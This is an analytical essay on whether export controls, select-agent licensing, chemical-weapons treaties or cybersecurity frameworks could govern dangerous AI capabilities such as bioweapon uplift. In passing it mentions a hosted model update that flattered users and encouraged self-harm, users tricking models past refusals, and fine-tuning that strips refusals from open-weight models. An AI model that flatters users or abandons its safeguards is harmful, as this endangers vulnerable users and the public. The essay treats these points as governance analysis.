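# Export controls, select-agent rules and nonproliferation regimes as precedents for controlling dangerous AI capabilities

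## Guarding an asset and controlling a hazard

Export controls, the US rules on dangerous pathogens, and the treaties on chemical and nuclear weapons restrict who may hold, move, use or learn about certain things because they can harm people on a large scale. Researchers and officials now ask whether some abilities of AI models need similar rules. Most computer security rules have a different aim, and a bank's customer database and a sample of smallpox virus illustrate the difference.

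The Code of Federal Regulations (2023) requires a US bank holding company to run a security program that keeps customer records secure and confidential and prevents access that could cause "substantial harm or inconvenience to any customer". The Federal Reserve's *Interagency Guidance on Response Programs for Unauthorized Access to Customer Information* also calls for a plan for breaches, including notice to customers. A thief who copies the database might empty accounts or impersonate their holders. The loss falls on the bank and on people who chose to do business with it, with little risk to a stranger in another country.

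Smallpox virus threatens the stranger too. The US government lists it among the pathogens and toxins known as select agents, which have the potential to pose a "severe threat to public health and safety". Under the current federal rule, eCFR's *Select Agents and Toxins*, nobody may possess, use or transfer a listed agent without a registration certificate, apart from some exemptions. A laboratory has the same duties whether it prizes its sample or would be glad to be rid of it.

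Asset-protection rules keep a valued system or its data safe from theft, tampering and outage, for the benefit of the owner and anyone who has entrusted something to the owner. Hazard-control rules govern who may hold, move, use or learn something because it can harm others.

In practice, guarding an asset and controlling a hazard share many tools. A lock on a freezer serves both purposes, and the select agent rule defines information security in terms of confidentiality, integrity and availability, the same three aims that guide ordinary computer security. The two differ when the owner wants to give the thing away. No asset-protection rule stops a software company from publishing its own source code, since the owner decides what the asset is worth, but a laboratory may not decide for itself to hand out smallpox virus.

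Guarding an asset and controlling a hazard also differ in how they treat legitimate users. Asset protection depends on telling legitimate users from intruders, and NIST (2024), the US standards institute, accordingly builds its Cybersecurity Framework around an organisation's own assets and mission. By that test, someone who pays for an AI service and logs in with a valid password is a legitimate user, even if they ask for help with a weapon.

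### What a developer can recall, and what it cannot

A dangerous capability is something a model can do that would materially help cause mass harm, such as assisting with a biological weapon or finding and exploiting software flaws. The definition requires material help because even a library provides some help. Researchers use the word "uplift" for how much more a person can achieve with a model than with other available tools.

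A model's capabilities come from its weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model, so developers have to decide who gets a copy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sets out a range of choices, from models that no outsider can use to models whose weights, data and code anyone may download.

With hosted access, people use a model over the internet while the developer keeps the weights. They may type into a chat application or send requests from their own software, but in either case the computation happens on machines that the developer runs or rents. The developer can log requests, block some of them, check who the customers are, close accounts, repair a fault for everyone at once, or withdraw the model. It can also surround the model with what are best called model safeguards: training to refuse harmful requests,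 classifiers that screen what goes in and comes out, and monitoring. (Nuclear safeguards, which come up below, are a matter of inspectors and accounts and have nothing to do with these.)

The developer of an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, gives up nearly all of that control. Users can switch off any filter that came with the model and pass copies on. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples they choose, to remove its refusals or add skills. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two releases by OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight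 model with more than three million downloads a month. It could have stopped distributing the model, but existing copies would have kept working.

Some points of control remain after a model is openly released. Platforms that host downloads can take the model down, which according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* is a real barrier for casual misusers, though a motivated one will find a copy elsewhere. Very large models are also somewhat easier to control. Most people will use the very largest open-weight models through cloud companies, which can verify customers and keep logs, according to a letter cited in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls for advanced AI. The Chinese developer Moonshot, for instance, recommends running its open-weight model Kimi K3 on 64 or more specialised chips, which few people own.

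Hosted access is only as effective a control as the security around the weights. A thief who copied them would have roughly what an open release provides, and perhaps a more capable model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but it cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. Asset protection therefore has a place in any scheme of hazard control for hosted models, though there is almost nothing left to protect once a model's weights have been openly released.

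The same trained model can be acceptable when a provider hosts it and dangerous when its weights are released. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that an assessor may judge a hosted model as deployed, with its refusals and monitoring in place, but should judge an open-weight model by the most that a well-resourced actor could extract from it through fine-tuning. An open-weight model should therefore count as crossing a danger threshold at a lower level of measured ability. Assessing a model's danger requires knowing the terms of access, whereas a virologist can say what a virus does without knowing where it is stored.

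### The parts that hazard-control regimes share

The existing regimes control very different things but share a common structure, which we should describe before asking whether any of them could cover an AI model.

Each regime defines a controlled item, which may be a material, an organism, a machine or a body of knowledge, and a regulated act, which people may not freely do with that item. Each also has some form of licence or registration through which a person or institution becomes an authorised holder. Exemptions allow ordinary activities to continue. For example, a hospital laboratory that unexpectedly finds a select agent in a patient's specimen does not commit an offence by having it, but must report the find and either destroy the agent or transfer it to a registered holder within a short period.

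Inspections and penalties make the rules enforceable. US health officials may visit a select agent laboratory without notice. The OPCW carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, the 1990s treaty that bans such weapons. The OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* explains that member states must make the prohibited conduct a crime in their own law, so that courts can try individuals and companies as well as hold governments to account. Finally, a regime needs a way to update its rules. The US health department most recently amended its main list of select agents in December 2024, and it can exclude a weakened strain when a laboratory shows that it no longer poses a severe threat.

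An AI regime would need a version of each part. The choice of which act to regulate is probably the most consequential, because it determines when the law first applies and to whom, and the four regimes differ sharply on it. US export law regulates transfers. *§ 734.13 Export*, a regulation from BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, covers both sending an item out of the country and releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside it. The law treats such a release as an export to that person's country (a "deemed export").

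The select agent program applies as soon as someone possesses a listed agent. The Chemical Weapons Convention applies a test based on purpose. Under the treaty text that NTI reproduces, toxic chemicals are weapons unless they are intended for a permitted purpose and held in types and quantities consistent with it. This test covers chlorine, which is not on the treaty's lists and is widely used in industry, but which attackers have used as a chemical weapon. The Department of Energy (2021) describes an accounting system for nuclear material. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) take measurements and visit sites to check that all of a state's material is present and that none has gone into weapons.

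| Regime | What triggers it | Nearest counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Export control | Transfer: an item or knowledge goes abroad or to a foreign person | Weights, or use of the model, reach a foreign person |
| Select agent program | Possession: someone holds a listed pathogen or toxin | A company holds the weights of a model with a dangerous capability |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Purpose: someone holds a toxic chemical for a use that the treaty does not permit | A user turns a model to making a weapon |
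| Nuclear safeguards | Accountable material: a state has nuclear material that inspectors can count | A company or state has the chips that train and run models |

Suppose a company in California trains a model that can find and exploit flaws in widely used software, and keeps the weights on its own machines. If the trigger for control is transfer, the company needs no permission until something reaches a foreign person, although access by a foreign engineer on its own staff might count. If the trigger is possession, it needs a licence as soon as the model exists, or at least as soon as tests reveal the ability. If the trigger is purpose, the company can use the model to repair software, but a criminal who uses it to break into a hospital violates the rules. If the authorities keep accounts of material, in this case chips, they may know about the training run before it begins.

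The last of these counterparts is the loosest, because nuclear material is the hazard itself, or most of it, whereas a chip is only a means of producing one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual practical case for controlling chips: computing power is detectable, since large training runs draw a great deal of electricity; excludable, since governments can restrict access to advanced chips; and quantifiable, since operations can be counted. Data, algorithms and finished models are much harder to govern in this way. But the same chips can train a dangerous model or a harmless one, so counting them gives at best a rough indication of what a model can do.

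### The question, and where the answers differ

It is unclear which of these triggers, if any, suits an ability inside a general-purpose product. A government can forbid nearly everyone to have smallpox virus with little loss, because a vial of it is a separate object with few uses. A dangerous AI capability comes mixed with things that people want. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that in biology, chemistry and programming, the skills that make leading models valuable to science and commerce seem to be the same ones that make them dangerous. It also shows that whether a model is open or closed may tell us little about its ability. In August 2025 OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on the practical know-how and troubleshooting involved in dangerous biology, and it scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading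 closed model of the time.

People who have thought about this give quite different answers. Defenders of cybersecurity frameworks hold that companies already know how to protect weights and manage access, and that extending this practice would do most of what is needed. Against them stand several groups who think the hazard needs rules of its own:

- Supporters of export control want to use a body of law that already covers knowledge as well as goods and that the executive branch can apply quickly.
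- Those who favour licensing would let only registered bodies hold the most dangerous models and only cleared people work with them, on the model of the select agent program.
- A purpose-based approach would leave the models alone and prohibit harmful ends, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for chemicals that industry cannot do without.
- Advocates of a treaty look to the nuclear regime; Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes counterparts to both the IAEA and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).
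- Sceptics of containment expect the capabilities to spread whatever governments do, and would spend the effort on defences against their use.

Much of the disagreement is about four questions of fact and judgment. One is whether anyone can define a dangerous capability well enough to write it into law. A list of pathogens names organisms, but an AI capability shows up only in tests. Tests can show that a model has an ability but cannot prove that it lacks one, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that evaluators cannot yet put an upper bound on what a model can do. The review *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that proposals for military AI often concentrate on specific, well-defined capabilities because a broad ban on software would be so hard to verify.

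Another question is whether a capability will spread once it exists. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) contrasts nuclear fission, which requires rare materials and complex infrastructure, with AI models, which spread easily once the weights or the know-how are out. If that is right, control depends on what happens before release and on whether other developers reach the same capability soon afterwards. Treaty advocates reply that using the know-how still requires chips, which come from a short supply chain.

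The positions also depend on whether anyone can vet as many users as AI services have. The US Attorney General can assess the people who run a select agent laboratory because each laboratory has a known staff and location. A popular AI service has vastly more users, most of whom will never ask for anything dangerous, and a check strict enough to catch the few who do might heavily burden the rest.

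Finally, the precedents differ in how readily the government could apply them under existing law. In July 2024, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues reviewed the US statutes that might support a system for tracking and licensing advanced AI, and rated how likely the government was to use each (*Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*). They judged further use of export regulations likely, use of the Atomic Energy Act somewhat unlikely without new legislation, and use of the chemical weapons statute or the select agent program unlikely. The ranking has held up so far, since the main direct test of any of these precedents, the June 2026 order on two of Anthropic's Claude models, was an export order. But it ranks what the executive branch could readily do under laws that Congress wrote for other purposes, and the regime that is easiest to invoke may not be the one that best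 fits the hazard.

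## The case for cybersecurity frameworks

A company can adopt a cybersecurity framework without waiting for Congress or the executive branch, which is a large part of the appeal. NIST publishes the best-known one. Defenders of this approach would extend that framework and the practices around it to AI models that could help someone cause mass harm.

### What the framework contains

The current version, Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, lists the outcomes that a good security programme achieves, which NIST sorts into six functions. Govern covers setting strategy, policy and responsibilities, and Identify covers working out what the organisation owns and what could go wrong. Protect covers safeguards such as logins, staff training and backups, and Detect covers looking for attacks. Respond covers handling an incident, and Recover covers restoring whatever it damaged. The functions divide into categories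 and then into 106 subcategories, each a short statement of a result, for example that the organisation authenticates its users. NIST points to other standards for ways to achieve these results and leaves the choice to the organisation.

Organisations apply the framework by writing profiles. A current profile records the outcomes an organisation achieves now, and a target profile records the ones it wants. The organisation then plans how to close the gap. A group with shared concerns can also publish a community profile for its members to start from. Four tiers, in ascending order Partial, Risk Informed, Repeatable and Adaptive, describe how rigorously an organisation manages its risks, not how dangerous its work is.

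Cybersecurity frameworks build on three older aims. Confidentiality means that only the right people can read the data, integrity means that nobody has improperly altered it, and availability means that it is there when people need it. Defacing a website damages its integrity and availability, while accidentally exposing a company's files to the internet compromises their confidentiality. All three are properties of the owner's system, and a model could explain to a customer how to make a nerve agent without compromising any of them.

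The framework is voluntary unless a government or business partner requires it. Each organisation decides how much risk it will tolerate, and may reduce, transfer, avoid or accept a risk. This makes sense when the organisation bears most of the loss. The more recent *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a NIST draft from October, likewise places technology risk in the context of an enterprise's own mission and business objectives.

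### NIST's guidance on AI

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, borrowed its format from NIST's cybersecurity framework. It is voluntary and, like the earlier framework, is divided into functions, categories and subcategories. Its four functions are Govern, Map (setting out what a system is for and whom it may affect), Measure and Manage. The cybersecurity framework borrowed the Govern function in turn, adding it a year later.

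The AI framework's main addition was a wider view of harm. It counts harm to people, organisations and ecosystems, including people who have never dealt with the developer. It treats security as one of several properties that a trustworthy system needs, such as safety and fairness.

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework acknowledges that handling personal data can embarrass people or expose them to discrimination even without a security incident, and NIST wrote a separate privacy framework to address this. Dangerous help from a model that is working normally seems to be the same kind of problem, with much higher stakes.

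Most of NIST's newer work on AI is unfinished. The AI Risk Management Framework is under revision, and the most direct extension of the Cybersecurity Framework is a community profile for AI that NIST released as a preliminary draft in December 2025. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) goes through all 106 subcategories and proposes priorities in three areas: securing an organisation's AI systems, using AI for defence, and thwarting attackers who use AI. The advice in the third area is for potential victims and does not tell a developer how to stop its own model from helping an attacker. The draft also excludes anything beyond cybersecurity. According to the project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, NIST held further working sessions in April and May 2026 and was still reviewing comments. Some of NIST's work now refers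 to "SI" because a White House order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", though legal definitions stay the same for now (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*).

NIST's separate *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) comes closer to hazard control. It is for developers of general-purpose models that other people might misuse. It too is voluntary and a draft, the second version after a first in July 2024. An update to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024) describes it as still active in August 2025, but no final version seems to have followed.

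NIST is also starting to take a broader view of incidents. A workshop in May 2026 drew more than 400 participants, and the resulting report, announced in NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), covers misuse and malfunction as well as attacks on AI systems. One next step is to update NIST's general guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents. If the updated guidelines include misuse, many security teams will have a reason to plan for it.

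### Why start from cybersecurity?

One argument for the framework is speed. NIST can adapt it to a new technology by writing a profile, as it did in September 2026 with a draft for federal agencies that use open radio networks (NIST's *Open Radio Access Networks (O-RAN) CSF Profile for Federal Agencies* (2026)). The AI profile went from concept paper to preliminary draft in ten months, faster than most legislation, although almost another year has passed without a final text.

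NIST reports that many private and public organisations, including federal agencies, already use the framework to manage their risks. An AI developer that has security staff, logs and a plan for incidents could extend these to cover misuse much sooner than a government could set up a licensing body. The guidance is voluntary, but KPMG (2026) suggests that regulators may come to treat the AI profile as a benchmark for whether a company has been diligent.

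A more substantive argument is that AI resembles cybersecurity more than it resembles other dangerous industries. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) starts from defence in depth, the principle that safety should not depend on any single safeguard. It illustrates the principle with an American bomber that broke up over North Carolina in 1961. Three of the four safety mechanisms on one of its nuclear bombs failed or disengaged, and a single low-voltage switch prevented a detonation.

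Nuclear engineers have developed this principle furthest, but Ee and colleagues doubt that the specific methods used in nuclear safety carry over to AI. There are only a few types of reactor, they fail in familiar ways, and operators can shut them down into a safe state. Cybersecurity staff deal with systems that change quickly, around 20,000 newly disclosed software vulnerabilities a year, and attackers who look for gaps in their defenses. AI developers face much the same difficulties.

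Ee and colleagues therefore propose borrowing three ways of organising the work: by function, by stage of a model's development, and by the methods that attackers use. They applied the first two to the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made in July 2023, and found gaps in governance, in reviews before release and in monitoring afterwards. Frameworks are useful for this because someone who works through a full list of outcomes is likely to notice what a set of promises leaves out.

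The strongest argument for cybersecurity frameworks is probably that models can be stolen. A developer loses control of a stolen model just as it does of an openly released one, and a licence or a purpose test will not restrain a thief. Any scheme that lets companies keep dangerous models therefore depends on those companies' security.

RAND, a US research institute, gave this argument a scale in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Its five security levels describe the strongest attacker that a developer could probably withstand:

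- Level 1: amateurs.
- Level 2: professional hackers looking for easy targets.
- Level 3: criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders.
- Level 4: routine operations by the most capable state agencies.
- Level 5: the operations to which those agencies give top priority.

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* judged that level 5 was out of reach at the time and would probably require help from the national security community. The scale turns a vague duty to protect the weights into a requirement that a government or company can specify and test. For example, a rule could require level 4 for any model above a given capability threshold. But the levels only describe resistance to theft, so a developer at level 5 could still sell customers access to dangerous capabilities or publish the weights.

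### A harm without a breach

Suppose a developer follows the Cybersecurity Framework conscientiously, with a profile that covers the usual security risks. A customer opens an account in their own name, pays with a valid card and logs in. Over several weeks they ask the model why their cultures of a dangerous bacterium keep failing, and never mention a weapon. The model gives the same good advice it would give any microbiologist, and that advice materially helps the customer towards a biological weapon. Nobody has stolen a password, altered a file or tricked the model.

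| Function | What the developer's staff find | Would they see a problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | A policy on theft, outages and legal duties | Only if managers chose to count harm to outsiders |
| Identify | A model on the inventory, with no known security flaw | Only if they count the model's ability as a risk |
| Protect | A customer who logged in properly and kept to their permissions | No |
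| Detect | Normal traffic, with no sign of an intruder | Only if someone screens what customers ask |
| Respond | No declared incident | No |
| Recover | Systems and data in working order | No |

Suppose instead that a stranger logs in with a stolen password and asks for a soup recipe. The Protect function has failed, Detect should pick up the intrusion, and Respond and Recover give the staff a procedure to follow. The framework leads them to treat this harmless request as a security incident, although it led them to treat the earlier request about the bacterium as an ordinary sale.

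Detect comes closest to addressing the real danger. One of its outcomes has organisations monitor "personnel activity and technology usage", but Megas and colleagues apply this to an organisation's own staff, who may paste sensitive data into an AI tool or fall for a fake video, and not to its customers. They also recommend that the logs of AI tools used for defence show each request, each response and whether the response complied with policy. A developer that kept such logs of its customers' use would have a record of the weapons help, but the record would be useful only if the developer had a policy on weapons help and someone checking for it.

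The Respond function would work reasonably well if anyone declared an incident. The developer could close the account, preserve the records and notify the authorities. The Recover function fits less well because it covers restoring systems and operations, which would not remove the knowledge the customer has gained.

The result also depends on how the customer got the help. If they had used a trick to get past the model's refusals, the security team could have treated it as an attack. NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI systems in November, and the 2025 edition already listed getting round a model's restrictions among attackers' aims, under the name "misuse enablement". Ee and colleagues draw a related distinction between methods that affect the model and methods that use the model to affect the world. Tricking a model into helping with weapons involves both. The customer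 in the example only used the model to affect the world, but the danger to the public is the same.

### Could a profile cover harm to outsiders?

Defenders of the framework can reasonably object that no competent AI developer would write such a narrow profile. A company could declare under Govern that it will not tolerate material help with mass-casualty weapons. It could then test its models for the ability to give such help under Identify, restrict some answers to vetted customers under Protect, and screen conversations under Detect. The framework lets each organisation define what counts as an incident, so the company could include weapons help, and Respond would then apply.

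Ee and colleagues proposed much of this in 2023. They wanted a shared catalogue of ways malicious people might use advanced models, like the existing catalogues of attacks on computer systems. They also urged whoever kept the catalogue to consider limiting public access, since it could help attackers. Such a limit would restrict who may learn something dangerous, so their cybersecurity proposal includes a small element of hazard control. They also held up Anthropic's tiered safety policy as an example, and Anthropic modelled its tiers on the biosafety levels laboratories use for pathogens.

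The objection is right that cybersecurity frameworks can represent harm to third parties, given a suitable profile. It gives much less reason to think that companies will write such a profile, or keep to it when it reduces their sales. NIST encourages organisations to move to a higher tier when risks or mandates are greater, or when a cost-benefit analysis supports it. A company's own analysis will include lawsuits and damage to its reputation, but it is unlikely to include the full harm an epidemic would do to people in other countries. A developer could accept that risk, record the decision properly and still be using the framework as NIST intended.

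Outside groups have asked NIST for firmer guidance. The advocacy group Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), a response to the misuse guidelines, puts risk thresholds first among five requested changes. But a threshold in a voluntary document still leaves the decision with the developer. A government could make a profile compulsory, with a fixed limit on the help a model may give. That would be a hazard-control rule written in cybersecurity terms, and like the other regimes it would need a legal definition, inspectors and penalties. The frameworks look well suited to organising the work inside a company once somebody has decided which harms it must prevent, but they are a poor way to make that decision when the company gains from the risk and other people bear it.

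### Does adopting a framework reduce harm?

There is some evidence for ordinary cybersecurity, most of it about specific measures. The British government reports that organisations that use the controls in its Cyber Essentials scheme make 92% fewer insurance claims. The scheme is much narrower than NIST's framework, and organisations that adopt it are probably more careful in other ways, so the controls may explain only part of the difference.

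Evidence about whole frameworks is weaker. Wide use of the NIST framework shows that organisations find it helpful or are expected to use it, not how much harm it prevents. Federal agencies have been required to use the framework since 2017, and several were still among the victims of the 2020 SolarWinds attack, in which hackers linked to Russia reached some 18,000 organisations through a software supplier's update. That doesn't settle whether the framework works, because nobody knows how many other attacks the same agencies stopped.

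There is almost no evidence on whether cybersecurity frameworks reduce the risk from dangerous AI capabilities. Megas and colleagues call setting priorities in the AI profile a "subjective exercise" that draws on expert judgment and observations from the field. Ee and colleagues tested whether their approach finds gaps in companies' promises, but not whether closing those gaps prevents misuse. No theft of model weights had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025, so researchers cannot compare developers that lost their weights with developers that kept them. The case for strong security around weights therefore depends on reasoning about what a thief could do. That reasoning is sound, but it gives no estimate of how much a given security level lowers the risk.

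## The case for export control and the deemed-export rule

A company that follows a cybersecurity framework decides for itself how much risk to impose on others. US export law gives that decision to the government for certain items and recipients, and a company that proceeds without permission may commit a crime. Under the deemed-export rule, the law can apply even to a conversation between two colleagues in the same US office.

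Most of the relevant rules are in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS administers. They cover commercial products that could also have military uses and some less sensitive military items. An exporter applies them by answering a series of questions, and can often stop after the first or second.

### From an item to a licence

The exporter first asks whether the item is "subject to the EAR". Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the term covers almost everything located in the United States, US-origin items anywhere in the world, and some foreign-made items that contain or derive from controlled American technology. Exclusions include sheet music, children's picture books, published information and fundamental research. Items subject to the EAR usually don't need a licence. According to BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023*, exports under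 a BIS licence made up 0.4% of all US exports that year.

The next step is classification. Each entry on BIS's Commerce Control List has a five-character Export Control Classification Number that reflects the type of item and its technical specifications. In 4E091, the number BIS created for AI model weights, the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. Items that are subject to the EAR but not on the list are designated EAR99, and exporters can send most of them abroad freely unless the destination, recipient or intended use is restricted. Exporters normally classify their own products. They can ask BIS for an official classification, but this took an average of 201 days in the 2023 fiscal year.

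"Technology" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. *Excluding Deemed Exports and Reexports from 15 C.F.R. § 742.6(a)(6)* (2023), an alert from the Commerce Department's inspector general, paraphrases it as the information needed to develop, produce, use, install, maintain or repair an item. The drawings for making a camera are technology, for example, while the camera itself is a commodity. The deemed-export rule also covers source code, which programmers write and read, but not object code, the version that a computer runs. Model weights do not fit neatly into any of these categories. If BIS had classed them as object code, showing them to a foreign employee in the United States would not have been a deemed export.

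A company "releases" technology when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals the technology, or when someone passes the technology on orally or in writing. Walking past a machine does not count if the visitor learns nothing controlled from it. Using a password to cause a release requires the same permission as sending the file. Unclassified files sent with strong end-to-end encryption can cross borders without counting as exports, provided that nobody deliberately stores them in a country under a US arms embargo. A foreign technician who can reach only the encrypted copy has not received the technology. It is harder to say whether a customer who uses a hosted model receives any technology, a question raised by the June 2026 order on two Claude models.

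The exporter then has to check the recipient's citizenship and residency status. BIS's *Deemed exports* explains that the rule does not apply to naturalised citizens or permanent residents of the United States. Nearly everyone else without US citizenship is a foreign person, even after years of working in the country on a temporary visa. BIS treats the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, so the exporter needs a licence if it would need one to send the same technology there.

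Even then, an exception may apply, such as one for certain technology and software that requires a written assurance from the recipient. Otherwise the company applies to BIS for a licence. Commerce Department OIG's *BIS' Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats* (2024) describes how a licensing officer reviews the application. The officer checks that the form is complete, validates the names and addresses, confirms the classification, and judges whether the stated use is plausible and the recipient acceptable. The officer also considers advice from BIS's enforcement staff and consults the Departments of Defense, Energy and State where they have authority to review the case. A senior officer must approve the result. The licence may come with security conditions that the company must follow.

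### How the arms-export rules differ

The State Department regulates weapons and other items on the US Munitions List under a separate set of rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The ITAR counterpart to "technology" is "technical data", broadly the information needed to design, make, operate or repair a defence article. A blueprint for a missile part is a typical example.

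ITAR is also stricter about nationality. Under 22 C.F.R. § 120.50, releasing technical data to a foreign person in the United States is an export to every country where that person holds or has ever held citizenship or holds permanent residency. Under the EAR, only the most recent citizenship or permanent residency counts. The ITAR rule makes sense if old loyalties, or relatives whom a foreign government could threaten, matter more than current citizenship. It also prevents an engineer from escaping a restriction by changing citizenship, unless the engineer becomes an American.

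ITAR also counts performing a defence service for a foreign person as an export, even when the work takes place in the United States. This difference may matter more for AI, because hosting a model that helps a customer solve a problem is arguably closer to providing a service than to handing over a file. But most of what a general-purpose model does is unrelated to defence articles, so ITAR would cover it only in special cases.

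### Publication and open-weight models

Two exclusions from the EAR determine how far export law could control open-weight models. The first covers published information. Unclassified technology or software counts as published once it is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on, and posting it on a public website is enough. It is then outside the EAR, so nobody needs a licence to send it to anyone.

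The government can control the weights of a hosted model, but not the same weights once the developer has openly released them, because they then generally count as published. This is reasonable if the aim is to keep technology from a rival state, since there is little point in requiring a license for what the rival can already read. It works poorly for controlling hazards, because open release reaches the most people and nobody can reverse it. Some open-weight models might not qualify as published, though, if their terms of use forbid users from sharing copies.

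BIS has already made exceptions to this exclusion, including for certain encryption software and computer files for making guns. A file that is ready to load into a 3D printer or machine tool to produce a firearm, or its frame or receiver, remains subject to the EAR even after someone posts it online. BIS could perhaps write a similar exception for the weights of models above some capability threshold. Like a gun file, weights are more than a description because the right machine can use them directly. The comparison is weaker in that a gun file makes a gun, whereas the same weights can help with a vaccine or a weapon.

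The other exclusion is for fundamental research, meaning research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely. The researchers must not have accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. If they intend to publish, the resulting technology is outside the EAR even before publication, so a university physics group with members from ten countries can discuss its results without export paperwork.

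The exclusion ends when a researcher or company decides to keep the results restricted or proprietary. A laboratory that trains a model for publication but withholds it after finding a dangerous capability may bring the model under the EAR. If the laboratory had released the weights, they would have stayed outside the EAR. The rule can therefore place the heavier burden on the more cautious choice, which is awkward for a regime meant to control hazards, though few developers would publish a dangerous model just to avoid export rules.

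The notes to the regulation contain a partial remedy. Researchers who voluntarily submit their work to the US government for review before publication can keep the exclusion, as long as they release the work in line with the review. An AI developer doing genuine fundamental research could use this to get a second opinion on a model before releasing it, but is not required to.

### A foreign engineer and a design file

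*Deemed Export*, guidance from the New Mexico Consortium, a research organisation, gives the example of infrared camera technology reaching a Chinese national in the United States. Suppose an American laboratory hires an engineer to improve such a camera, and the job requires a design file the laboratory bought from a manufacturer. Suppose also that the file's classification requires a licence for export to China but not to Canada.

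The laboratory first confirms that the file is not public. The engineer's manager points out that the team will publish its results and asks whether the fundamental research exclusion applies. The exclusion may well cover the results, but not controlled technology that the laboratory releases to the engineer for the research. So the answer depends on the engineer's status. The table also gives the result if the file were ITAR technical data, such as the design of a weapon sight.

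| The engineer | Under the EAR | If the file were ITAR technical data |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese citizen on a work visa | Export to China, so a licence is needed | Export to China |
| A former Chinese citizen, now only a Canadian citizen, on a work visa | Export to Canada, so no licence is needed | Export to both Canada and China |
| A Chinese citizen with permanent residence in the United States | No deemed export | No deemed export |

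In the first case, the laboratory may have had to decide whether it needed an export licence before the engineer arrived, because employers must certify this on the visa form for some foreign workers. Until BIS grants a licence, colleagues must not show the engineer the file, describe its controlled contents in a meeting or share the password to the folder. The laboratory can store an encrypted copy on a system that the engineer maintains, as long as the engineer cannot get the key. If the engineer becomes a permanent resident the following month, the laboratory no longer needs a licence, even though the engineer and the file pose the same risk as before.

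As the example shows, the deemed-export rule uses nationality as a rough guide to whether knowledge will reach a foreign government. An American colleague who plans to misuse the file needs no licence to read it. The EAR do take purpose into account elsewhere, by restricting some activities of Americans that support nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, wherever they take place. But the deemed-export rule itself would not apply to an American who uses an AI model to make a pathogen at home.

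### Licensing and compliance in practice

In the 2023 fiscal year, BIS processed 37,943 applications, approving 85%, returning 13% without action and denying 2%. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* gives a total of about 30,500 for calendar year 2025, with an average processing time of 62 days. These figures combine deemed exports with shipments of goods. A June 2026 House amendment by Meeks (2026) would require BIS to report processing times for deemed exports separately, which would make it easier to tell how the deemed-export rule works in practice.

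BIS calls 62 days expeditious because the law allows 90. But a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) compares the figure with 38 days in 2023, and cites reports that some routine applications have been on hold indefinitely while the Commerce Department has lost about a fifth of its staff. In the survey for the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026), 35% of companies cited delays in deemed-export licences. The council represents businesses that want faster approvals, so its survey is better evidence that delays occur than of how much damage they do.

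For a 2024 audit, the inspector general sampled 76 of 17,801 approved applications for exports to China and found none that BIS had approved contrary to its regulations. This suggests that officers review applications carefully, but it provides little evidence about what happens after approval or about releases for which nobody applied.

Oversight of deemed exports has long been weak. In 2002 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the Commerce Department monitor whether organisations were following the security conditions in their deemed-export licences. In 2011 the department still had no programme for doing so. In 2022 GAO found that the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had not fully assessed which universities were most at risk of unauthorised transfers. A BIS official later told the inspector general that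 the department had carried out the 2002 recommendation and all but one of those from 2022, but the inspector general did not verify this.

BIS has also exempted some of the technology it considers most sensitive from the deemed-export rule. In October 2022 it restricted exports to China of advanced chips, the equipment for making them and related technology, but it left deemed exports out of the new licence requirements. A US chip company could therefore show the newly controlled technology to a Chinese employee in the United States without applying for a licence. BIS and the other agencies judged that access to foreign talent would benefit national security more than the licences would. Industry agreed in public comments, warning of losing experienced staff and disrupting long projects.

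The employee still may not pass the technology on to China. To prevent that, BIS relies partly on companies' own controls, such as vetting, access limits and non-disclosure agreements. It told the inspector general that companies have good reason to maintain them, since a leak could ruin the business or lead to prosecution. The inspector general did not dispute the policy, but noted that BIS had no programme to check whether these controls worked. BIS eventually agreed to do more, mainly by reaching out to the companies.

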